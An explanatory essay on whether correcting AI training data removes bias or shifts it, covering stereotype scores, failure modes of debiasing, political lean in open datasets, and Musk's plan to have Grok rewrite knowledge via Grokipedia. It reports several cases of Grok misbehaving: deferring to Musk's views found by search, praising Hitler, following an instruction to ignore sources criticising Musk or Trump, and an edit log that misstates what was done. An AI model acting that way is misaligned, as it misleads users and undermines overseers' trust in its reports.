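# Does correcting an AI model's training data remove bias or shift it?

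## What does it mean to correct bias in training data?

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from examples, called training data. It picks up associations from those examples as well as grammar. If most nurses in the examples are women, the model tends to write about nurses as women. Developers who want a less biased model therefore often change the training data. Critics object that whoever makes the change replaces the old bias with their own. The dispute is hard to settle because people use "bias" to mean several different things, and because a correction can lower one measurement of bias while shifting the bias elsewhere.

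### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make that token slightly more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions.

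Training a model to predict the next token treats prejudice and grammar alike, as patterns in the text. Suppose "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" in 90% of cases in the training text and by "he" in 10%. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives "she" the probability p and "he" the probability 1 − p, the average penalty is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.9. The best prediction therefore reproduces the proportion in the text, whatever the reason for that proportion.

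Training happens in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The resulting base model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with a much smaller set of chosen examples and ratings. Some examples show a request with a good answer. Others pair a better answer with a worse one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the better one.

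The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, which gives an idea of the proportions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report about 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. Base training for the larger model took about 47 days, including two short follow-up stages on selected data, and post-training took about nine. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed most of the same post-training recipe, with 2.1 million worked examples and then 150,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

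Changing the pretraining data means training the model again from the start. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) estimates that this takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor even for BERT, a fairly simple language model from 2018, and gives this as a reason why most research on removing bias has worked on finished models instead. Changing the post-training data takes far less computation, but the model has already learned its associations by that stage.

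### Ways of changing the data

Curation means deliberately choosing what goes into the training data and how much weight it gets. Its bluntest form is filtering, which drops documents that a rule or a classifier (a small program that sorts text into categories) marks as unwanted. The Olmo team removed 84.6% of its initial 252.6 billion web documents using rules against spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and languages other than English.

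Reweighting, or balancing, changes how often a kind of text appears in training. The Olmo team raised the share of science and software pages and included the pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times. A developer can also add material that the corpus lacks. The Olmo team collected academic PDFs, which made up 13.6% of the final mix, and a developer who thinks the corpus mentions too few women might add biographies of women scientists.

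Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of sentences with the word that indicates a group swapped, for example "she" for "he". Trhlik and colleagues used a small corpus built to resemble what a child hears and reads. They added a swapped copy of every sentence that had a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger. Relabelling changes the judgements people have attached to the data. If raters had marked the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, a developer could change the label to "harmless" before training a model on it.

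Rewriting changes the data most, because it replaces the source text with a version written by a model. Trhlik and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 to rewrite toxic sentences while keeping their meaning, and the Olmo team used Qwen3 to rewrite mathematical web pages. Elon Musk also plans to have a model rewrite all of human knowledge.

The Olmo team made most of its data choices for reasons unrelated to bias. It set the mix of topics by training many tiny models on different mixes and keeping the proportions predicted to give the best results on tests of skills such as mathematics, code and general knowledge. Such choices still change which people and opinions appear in the training data, and on one view no choice of data is neutral.

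### Four things people call bias

The simplest kind of bias is a departure from a known fact. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude stating, falsely, that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. Here the fact is the baseline, the standard for measuring bias.

A model has a stereotyped association if it tends to assign a higher probability to a sentence when that sentence fits a stereotype. The association need not involve any false statement. The usual baseline is no preference between the stereotyped sentence and its opposite.

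Unequal treatment of groups is bias in a model's decisions, such as recommending a loan for one applicant and refusing another who differs only in age, gender or race. The usual baseline is the same decision for both applicants.

Political slant is a consistent lean towards one camp in a model's positions, wording or choice of facts. The obvious baseline, an even balance between the main parties, works poorly wherever one party is wrong on the facts, because a model that takes a middle position then commits an error of the first kind.

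A model can have one kind of bias without another. For example, it may treat every loan applicant alike but still associate "nurse" with "she". So a claim that a correction "reduced bias" means little unless we know which bias was reduced and what baseline it was compared against.

Baselines can conflict. For example, no correction can make an image generator's pictures of nurses match both the actual workforce and an even split between women and men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses US labour statistics for comparison, and in those statistics 87% of registered nurses are women. If a generator draws 100 nurses and 87 are women, it matches the workforce but misses an even split by 37 points. Drawing 50 women and 50 men would achieve the even split but miss the workforce figure by the same 37 points.

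The two baselines, an even gender split and the actual workforce, can require the same correction up to a point. Gupta and Brown generated images with four versions of the image model Stable Diffusion and used software to classify the apparent gender of the people in them. Women hold 82% of US social work jobs, but only 22% of the social workers in version 2.1's images were women, which is too few by either baseline. With the newer SD 3 Medium, the figure was 55%, close to an even split but still 27 points below the workforce share. Raising it further would bring the images closer to the workforce but move them away from an even split.

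The workforce baseline is also uncertain, because the share of women depends on how an occupation is defined and which country is measured. "Cleaner" may mean a janitor (about 29% women in the US) or a maid (about 89%), and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorted occupations by Finnish statistics and found that the image generator DALL-E 3 drew women in 46.8% of its pictures for jobs where women hold over 90% of the posts, but in just 3.2% for jobs that are balanced in Finland. The near-even 46.8% therefore came from a general tilt towards men, though someone who looked only at the jobs held mostly by women and used an even split as the baseline would call the model nearly fair. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) also found a tilt towards men relative to US workforce figures.

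A request for a picture of a nurse does not specify whether the user wants the world as it is or as it should be. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 sets of test questions for bias in language models and found that more than half did not specify this either. Thirty-two of the 37 sets rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. That standard fails where the differences are real, and Wang and colleagues cite Google Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis as a symptom. Their own test separates questions of fact from questions of value. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reused only the value questions, because a wrong answer about a fact may only show that the model doesn't know it.

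The right baseline for the nurses depends on what the picture is for, so it cannot be determined by measurement. There is reason to match the workforce when illustrating a report on the labour market, but reason to depart from it in a careers leaflet for schoolchildren.

### The stereotype score

Much of the evidence on language models uses a single number, the stereotype score. A test presents pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it, and records which of the two the model finds likelier:

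stereotype score = 100 × (items where the stereotyped sentence is likelier) ÷ (all items)

Suppose a test has ten items, five about gender and five about religion, and the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely on all five gender items and two of the religion items. Its score is 70, because it favored the stereotyped sentence on seven of the ten items. A score of 50 means no overall preference, 100 means the model always favors the stereotyped sentence, and 0 means it never does.

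*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) introduced the stereotype score, with 16,995 test items on gender, profession, race and religion. It keeps the group fixed and varies what follows. In one item the context is "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotyped continuation is "He doesn't speak English", and the opposite is "He went to college and is a teacher." *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) keeps the sentence and swaps the group across 1,508 pairs. In one pair, an important discovery is one "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist" or from a male one. *CrowS-Pairs* compares the probability of the words the two sentences share, given the group word, so that a common name like John has no advantage over a rarer one like Shaniqua. The three language models it tested scored between 60.5 and 67.0.

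The score has several weaknesses. It measures how often a model prefers the stereotype but not how strongly, so a slight preference on an item counts the same as a heavy one. A score of 50 may also come from strong preferences that cancel out, half for the stereotype and half against it, so Nangia and colleagues also looked at how far apart the two probabilities were. Scores from small tests are also noisy. One widely used portion of StereoSet has only 78 items on religion, and a model choosing at random would miss 50 by more than five points about two times in five. Both tests come from crowdworkers in the United States, so they cover American stereotypes. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that the short, isolated sentences in CrowS-Pairs miss bias that appears only in longer text.

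### Four ways a correction can shift bias

A correction removes bias to the extent that it brings a model closer to the chosen baseline without creating or hiding a bias elsewhere. A correction can appear to succeed but fall short of this in four ways, and a different observation reveals each one.

Reversal is a correction that goes past the baseline, so that the bias now runs the other way. If the model in the ten-item example drops from 70 to 30, it is as far from 50 as before. Reporting only that the score fell by 40 points would make this look like an improvement, and *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a lower score is not always preferable. Detecting reversal requires the baseline and the scores before and after correction. Whether a result counts as reversal can depend on which baseline is used. For example, 60% women among pictured social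 workers overshoots an even split but is still below the share of women among US social workers.

Displacement occurs when a correction lowers bias on one attribute or group and raises it on another. Suppose a correction for gender takes the ten-item model from five stereotyped gender items to three, while the stereotyped religion items go from two to four. The total is still seven and the overall score is still 70, but the gender score falls from 100 to 60 and the religion score rises from 40 to 80. This shift is visible only if each group is scored separately, including groups the correction did not target.

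*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) ran this kind of check on ten models, aiming each correction at one of StereoSet's four topics and then measuring all four. The targeted topic improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while 31.5% of the measurements on the other topics got significantly worse. These results are limited evidence about correcting training data, because the study changed finished models' internals or instructions, not their training data. The figures also come from a combined measure, which multiplies the stereotype score's closeness to 50 by the model's ability to prefer a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one. A fall in that measure can mean that bias increased, which displacement requires, or that the model got worse at language.

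A correction conceals bias when it lowers the measured bias but leaves bias that the test does not measure. The model then scores well on the test that guided the correction but badly on a different test of the same bias, such as one of the recommendations it gives to job applicants. In an early case described by Chand and colleagues, researchers found a "gender direction" in the numerical representations of words and subtracted it, which made the words look neutral on the standard measure. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that words with the same gender stereotype still clustered together afterwards. Other corrections carry the same risk, because tests of sentence probabilities, like the stereotype score, correlate only weakly with tests of what models do in practical tasks, as Trhlik and colleagues note in their review of the field.

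Substitution is a correction that replaces the source's slant with that of the corrector, who may be a person, a company or another model. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because the new slant may look neutral to anyone who shares it. When Trhlik and colleagues had Llama rewrite the toxic sentences in their corpus, bias fell surprisingly little, and they suggest that the rewriting may have introduced Llama's own style and biases. They used only one rewriter, so this remains a guess. A proper test would give the same source text to two correctors with different known leanings, train a model on each version, and check whether each model leans the way its corrector does. If so, the slant came from the corrector.

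## What did Musk propose, and was his diagnosis right?

In 2023 Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In June 2025 he objected to an answer Grok gave on X, his social network, about political violence. Gold reports in *Experts worry he's trying to make Grok 4 in his image* that Musk called the answer "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", although Grok had cited government sources such as the Department of Homeland Security.

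On June 21 Musk announced a remedy. xAI would use its next model, Grok 3.5, which he thought of renaming Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". It would then retrain on the rewritten text. Axios' *Musk's thumb on history's scale* (2025) quotes his reason: "Far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data." (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses.)

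Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, which he described as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Many people replied with falsehoods. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found replies claiming that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios found replies denying the Holocaust. The replies don't show which submissions xAI kept.

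Musk gave more detail in September 2025 at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. According to Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source*, he said that Grok identifies what is true, partly true, false or missing in a source such as a Wikipedia page, then rewrites it to remove the false claims, correct the partly true ones and fill the gaps.

Those verdicts can't all be checked against facts. If a page gives the wrong year for a battle, the right year is the same whatever the corrector's politics. But no fact determines how much context a page should have. An editor who adds a true paragraph about a scandal to one politician's biography, but leaves out a rival's scandal, has slanted the encyclopedia without writing a false sentence. So deleting errors can remove bias in a fairly plain sense, while adding what is "missing" leaves much more room to replace one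 bias with another.

### How xAI made and ran Grokipedia

The clearest public example of the rewriting is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched on October 27, 2025 with 885,279 articles, when English Wikipedia had over 7 million. Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", using whatever else it could find on the public internet.

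Grok left many Wikipedia articles almost unchanged. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, ran the entry for "Monday" through a plagiarism checker and found a 96% match with Wikipedia's, though Grokipedia's version had dropped all 22 references. Where the text differed, the new material often lacked a supporting source or introduced a misleading or opinionated claim. For example, Grok added to the entry on the singer Feist that her father had died in May 2021, and cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie songs. Tuquero chose the examples rather than sampling at random, so they don't give an error rate. PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that published the article, also later withdrew a charge against Grokipedia's entry on the Nobel Prize in Physics because the mistake was Tuquero's. Researchers have since measured whether the rewritten articles lean differently from Wikipedia's.

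Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University analysed the suggestions, and CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by February 2026 more than three-quarters of them came from Grok. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it didn't approve its own suggestions automatically. It proposed adding a congresswoman's quarrel with a television host to her entry, for example, then rejected the idea as too minor. It also proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him, a day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times.

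Errors could last even while the system was working. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, recounts in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that her own entry contained a false claim about Twitter's handling of a news story on Hunter Biden's laptop. She flagged it, and Grok took around two weeks to correct it.

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit and found essentially no decisions on edits after about April 24, 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were stuck in review. To check whether Grok was only avoiding sensitive topics, they submitted an edit with a dull, well-sourced fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, and it got stuck too. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and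 found no changes to the text.

DiResta and Robertson found a second problem in the public log of edits. Grok seems to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia around March 14. Each suggestion pointed to a particular passage, and when the rewrite altered that passage, some accepted suggestions switched to "rejected" in the log. Nine of the ten launch-week edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales are now marked as rejected, although the article seems to include them. The log is the main public record of how Grok makes its corrections. If it is unreliable, an outsider who finds a slanted sentence can't easily tell whether it came from Wikipedia, a reader or Grok.

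Grokipedia had started updating articles again by September 30, 2026, according to Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, a report on the Russian business site rb.ru. By then, Grok had checked the entries on Barack Obama and Musk.

### Has any Grok model learned from rewritten text?

Musk proposed publishing a rewritten encyclopedia and training a model on it. Grokipedia's text is public and xAI could easily include it in a training corpus, but it remains unclear whether it has. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists its training datasets and training methods among the things xAI did not disclose. In Musk's plan, the model he thought of calling Grok 4 was to do the rewriting, so a later model would have been the first to be trained on the result.

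SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has absorbed xAI. In August 2026, he told SpaceX staff at a company-wide meeting that Grok would also learn from internal company data. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* quotes him as saying "In a way, it will be trained on you". He asked employees to think of themselves as the model's parents and said it would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs, which he considered a good thing. SpaceX has not specified which messages, records or software logs it will use.

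This is a different aim from deleting errors. A model that inherits the beliefs of one company's engineers takes on the slant of a chosen group. Critics of the June 2025 plan feared something close to this, but Musk presents it as a benefit. The effect on Grok's views would depend on the data. Rocket designs and bug reports would probably teach it engineering and very little politics.

### The case for rewriting, and the case against

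Musk's plan has a serious argument behind it. A model learns the patterns in its pretraining text, including common falsehoods. Developers already drop most of the web and rewrite some of what remains, as the Olmo team did. Volunteers could never check the whole web against court records, statistics and original papers and correct it. If a capable model can, it makes sense to fix a false claim once, before training, rather than correct every later model that repeats it.

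Some known errors also fit Musk's complaint. Claude, for example, got a "politically incorrect" fact wrong when it said that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. Wikipedia, the obvious place to start rewriting, may also be slanted. Paoli cites a 2024 report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia articles tended to mention prominent left-leaning US politicians with more positive sentiment than right-leaning ones. The institute called this "suggestive evidence" of bias. It can't be more than that, because differences in what the politicians did could also explain the difference in sentiment.

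The argument works only if the corrector is more accurate than the text it corrects, and Grok learned from the same "garbage" that it is supposed to remove. A model can still correct some errors by detecting that two sources contradict each other and looking up a third. This method helps much less with errors that nearly all the sources share, or with judgements about emphasis. Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a security and trust initiative at Cornell Tech, told CJR that he would not trust Grok on its own with any kind of fact-checking.

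Other critics worry more about who controls the correction. Particle.news' *Elon Musk Plans AI-Driven Rewrite of Human Knowledge* reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984*, in which the state rewrites old records to fit its current position. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, called Grokipedia "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". Musk's company owns both the model that writes the articles and the site that publishes them, and McGrady thinks Musk may be building a centrally controlled system for producing knowledge. Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) objects that Grokipedia blends established knowledge into "one opaque voice" and that Musk decides what counts as neutral.

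Rumman Chowdhury, who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her in 2022, thinks the problem is wider than Musk because a few companies control the leading models and may have different incentives from their users. She told Axios that "Elon is just dumb enough to say the quiet part out loud", and suggested treating powerful models more like public utilities. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, similarly told Czopek that every model is aligned to some set of ideals and that chatbots reflect their creators.

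Who controls an encyclopedia affects whether anyone finds its mistakes, although one man's version could be accurate and thousands of volunteers could share a blind spot. Joseph Reagle, who studies communication at Northeastern University, credits Wikipedia's quality to a large community working on it together, and DiResta and Robertson point out that its edit histories and arguments are public. A reader with different politics from the editors can therefore see where a slant came in and challenge it. On Grokipedia that reader could only submit a form, and from April 2026 submitted forms went unprocessed for months. I give this objection more weight than the comparison with Orwell because it holds even if Musk's intentions are good.

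### Do the training data lean left?

Musk's diagnosis combines two claims, that training text is full of errors and that it repeats the slant of left-leaning media. The slant is easier to measure. Grok's training data are secret, but in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined six datasets used to train three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their training data don't overlap.

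They took about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models, Gemma and Qwen, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with Gemma breaking ties. "Neutral" covered centrist documents and those with no political content. The last column below shows the number of left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

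| Dataset | What it trained | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, worked examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
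| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Every dataset leaned left, although around 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral. The labelling probably understates the lean. On news articles that people had already labelled, the two models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, mostly mistaking the rest for neutral. Ceron and colleagues also counted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, without relying on the labelling, and again found a left lean in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

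So Musk was right about the direction of the lean, at least for these datasets and if the baseline is an even balance. But the lean doesn't show how much of the data is false, because the labels record only which side a document takes. An article in favour of renewable energy can be correct in every sentence. The two sides also tended to write about different topics, with left-leaning documents often dealing with minority rights, affordable housing or gender equality, and right-leaning ones with taxation, Christianity or gun laws. If Grok deleted every falsehood from such a corpus, the ratio of left to right might barely change. Making the ratio even would mean removing or altering accurate documents because of their politics, or adding new ones from the other side. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend that, but they do ask developers to disclose what their data contain.

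The table gives another reason to doubt Musk's diagnosis. He blamed "uncorrected data", but the most lopsided datasets are the two for post-training, which developers put together deliberately. Among the pretraining corpora, the less curated RefinedWeb and The Pile lean further left than the two used for Olmo 3, but that difference is much smaller than the one between pretraining and post-training data. A developer who rewrote only the pretraining corpus would therefore be correcting the less skewed data. However, post-training data contain less political content overall, and Ceron and colleagues could compare the two stages only for Olmo 3.

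### Do models take their politics from the data?

Ceron and colleagues next compared the data's positions with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration. For the data, another language model marked whether each document supported or opposed a policy, and the stance was

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting + opposing documents)

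The stance runs from −1, when every document that takes a side opposes the policy, to 1, when they all support it. With 75 documents for and 25 against, it is 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the team used 239 statements from European websites that help voters compare parties, such as that childcare should be free at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions, including negated ones, and sampled 30 answers to each, because models often change their answer when the wording changes.

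The stances of Olmo 3's base model closely matched those in its late pretraining data, with a correlation of 0.91. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. After the model was fine-tuned on worked examples, the correlation between its stances and those in the examples was 0.96. These results suggest that the pattern was already there before post-training. The estimates are rough because they cover only eight issues, and the 95% interval for the base model runs from 0.59 to 0.98. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many unusable answers.

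Ceron and colleagues say these correlations don't establish cause. Nobody changed the data, retrained the model and checked whether its stances changed. The pretraining datasets also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances, so Olmo 3 would probably match datasets it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. That makes it hard to attribute its stances to its own corpus.

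Correlation also doesn't measure how far the model's stances are from the data's. If the data have stances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model has 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the model is far more one-sided than its data on every issue. So we can't tell from a high correlation whether a model copied the lean of its data or exaggerated it.

### Instructions and web search also move the answers

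A company can change a chatbot's politics without touching the training data, by editing the system prompt, the instructions it places ahead of the conversation. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. The timing doesn't prove that the new instructions were responsible, because xAI had announced other improvements that weekend, and Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence in the instructions can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

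An earlier and clearer case came in February 2025, when users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI confirmed the change, blamed an employee and reversed it. The company later began publishing Grok's system prompts, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* notes that xAI can also change the answers through updates on its own servers, so a published prompt doesn't rule out hidden changes.

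Web search is another influence, since the model reads pages while answering. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's admission that when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic to align itself with the company. xAI responded by changing the prompts.

The largest test of this kind came just before the 2026 US midterm elections. The research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The researchers gave the models only the name of each race and told them to pick one candidate without hedging. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times per race. Grok picked Republicans 92% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats 97% of the time.

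The counts in 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, show that the 92% is a share of the answers naming a major-party candidate. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) incorrectly describes it as a share of the races. Of Grok's 1,437 answers, 952 named a Republican, 86 named a Democrat and 375 were refusals. Republicans therefore made up 92% of its major-party picks and 66% of all its answers.

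The test also forced a choice that users of the ordinary apps would rarely see. Convovo sent its questions through the interface for software developers, and the consumer apps refused the same question, though Parikh says simple prompts got around this. OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect the normal experience of ChatGPT. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) offers some support for that objection. In the study, 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. However, answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations.

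Convovo then turned web search off for 30 races. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24, picked one Republican and refused five times. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice comes largely from its weights, whereas Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. With search on, Grok had cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. A larger run without search asked about all 479 races three times each, and Grok refused every time in 441 of them. That run also supplied the candidates' names and parties, so it doesn't isolate the effect of turning search off.

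Parikh's explanation is plausible, but a refusal doesn't show that a model has no lean, and three choices are too few to reveal one. Something must also lead Grok to those sources. It could be post-training, the search tool or hidden instructions, which might be in the roughly 1,240 extra tokens that each request to Grok carried and the researchers could neither read nor remove. Grok also doesn't always read conservative sites. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read when voters asked about Senate races, and found that Grok relied heavily on the *New York Times*. If search matters as much as Parikh thinks, Grok's voting recommendations could still change with its search results even if xAI retrained it on a perfectly corrected corpus.

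## Does choosing data always put the chooser's values into it?

Blackburn's view that every model is aligned to some set of ideals covers far more than Grok. If he is right, the Olmo team put its values into Olmo 3 even when it threw out spam, and nobody can correct a corpus neutrally. The argument behind this view runs roughly as follows:

1. No corpus contains everything.
2. Leaving something out requires a criterion for what to leave out.
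3. The data do not supply the criterion.
4. The criterion therefore reflects what somebody values.
5. So every corpus reflects somebody's values.

No corpus contains everything. A copy of the entire public web would still lack private letters and nearly all conversation. Even a developer with every text ever written would have to decide how often to show each one to the model, and showing each document once gives the most weight to the people who write the most. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) studies filters that pick out "high-quality" text and also concludes that no corpus is truly general-purpose.

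The need for a criterion is less obvious, because a developer could drop documents at random. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, considers a scientist who settles an arbitrary choice by rolling a die. It isn't clear which moral or political view she would be relying on. Taking a random tenth of the web likewise requires no opinion about any single page. But it keeps the web's proportions, so if nine in ten nurses on the web are women, about nine in ten will be women in the sample too. The developer has still chosen to use the web and to leave its proportions alone. Betz thinks critics have a stronger reply, that people shouldn't leave a choice to a die when it could seriously harm others. But that is a reason why choosers *ought* to consult their values, whereas the original argument was that they can't avoid it.

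### Why the data do not supply the criterion

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls the idea that one can reason from the facts alone "Dragnet objectivity", after a television detective who wanted "just the facts". Johnson objects that any finite set of facts fits more than one conclusion. For example, records in which 90% of nurses are women fit both the prediction that 90% of future nurses will be women and the prediction that the share will fall. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that the future will resemble the past. Johnson says that, on a blunt analysis, this one assumption explains why algorithms trained on the records of an unjust society predict more injustice.

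This objection applies even if the facts are "raw", meaning unaffected by how people collected them. Johnson grants for the sake of argument that facts can be raw, and refers readers who doubt it to *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, a 2013 volume edited by Lisa Gitelman.

Filtering has the same gap. A program can count the insults in a document, but the count doesn't determine how many are too many. Something besides the data has to set that limit, but it could be a technical assumption or a preference for simple rules rather than a moral or political value. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that values are involved. The best further reason to think they are concerns the consequences of mistakes.

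### Weighing one mistake against another

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should require stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

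Musk's plan to delete errors involves the same judgement. Suppose Grok estimates that a claim is false with probability p. Let k be the harm of keeping a false claim and l the harm of deleting a true one. Deleting does less expected harm than keeping when

p × k > (1 − p) × l, which means p > l ÷ (k + l)

If deleting a truth is as bad as keeping a falsehood, Grok should delete any claim that is more likely false than true. If deleting a truth is nine times as bad, Grok should delete only claims that are at least 90% likely to be false. Two honest correctors could therefore agree on the probability of every claim in Wikipedia and still produce different encyclopedias, because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

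Filters raise the problem on a larger scale. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 documents in a corpus are abusive, and the developer can use a strict filter, a lax one or none.

| Choice | Abusive documents kept | Harmless documents lost | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Lax filter | 120 | 150 | 270 |
| Strict filter | 30 | 900 | 930 |

Compared with the lax filter, the strict one catches 90 more abusive documents and loses 750 more harmless ones. If a is the harm of keeping one abusive document and h the harm of losing one harmless document, the strict filter is better only when

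30a + 900h < 120a + 150h, which means a > (750 ÷ 90)h ≈ 8.3h

So the strict filter is better only if keeping one abusive document is worse than losing about 8.3 harmless ones. No one can tell from the 10,000 documents whether it is.

A developer who picks the filter that makes the fewest mistakes, which is the lax one with 270, is still making a judgement about harm. Adding up the mistakes treats keeping one abusive document as exactly as bad as losing one harmless document. Johnson makes the point with image recognition. A program that spots people correctly 70% of the time may be good enough for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car needs one that is nearly perfect.

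Experiments would help to some extent. The developer could train a model on each version of the corpus, then measure each model's knowledge and how often it produces abuse. If the extra 90 abusive documents made no difference to the model's behaviour, the developer would have no reason to use the strict filter. If they did, the developer would have to decide how much knowledge to give up for a given reduction in abuse, and the answer would probably differ between a tutor for children and a research tool for historians.

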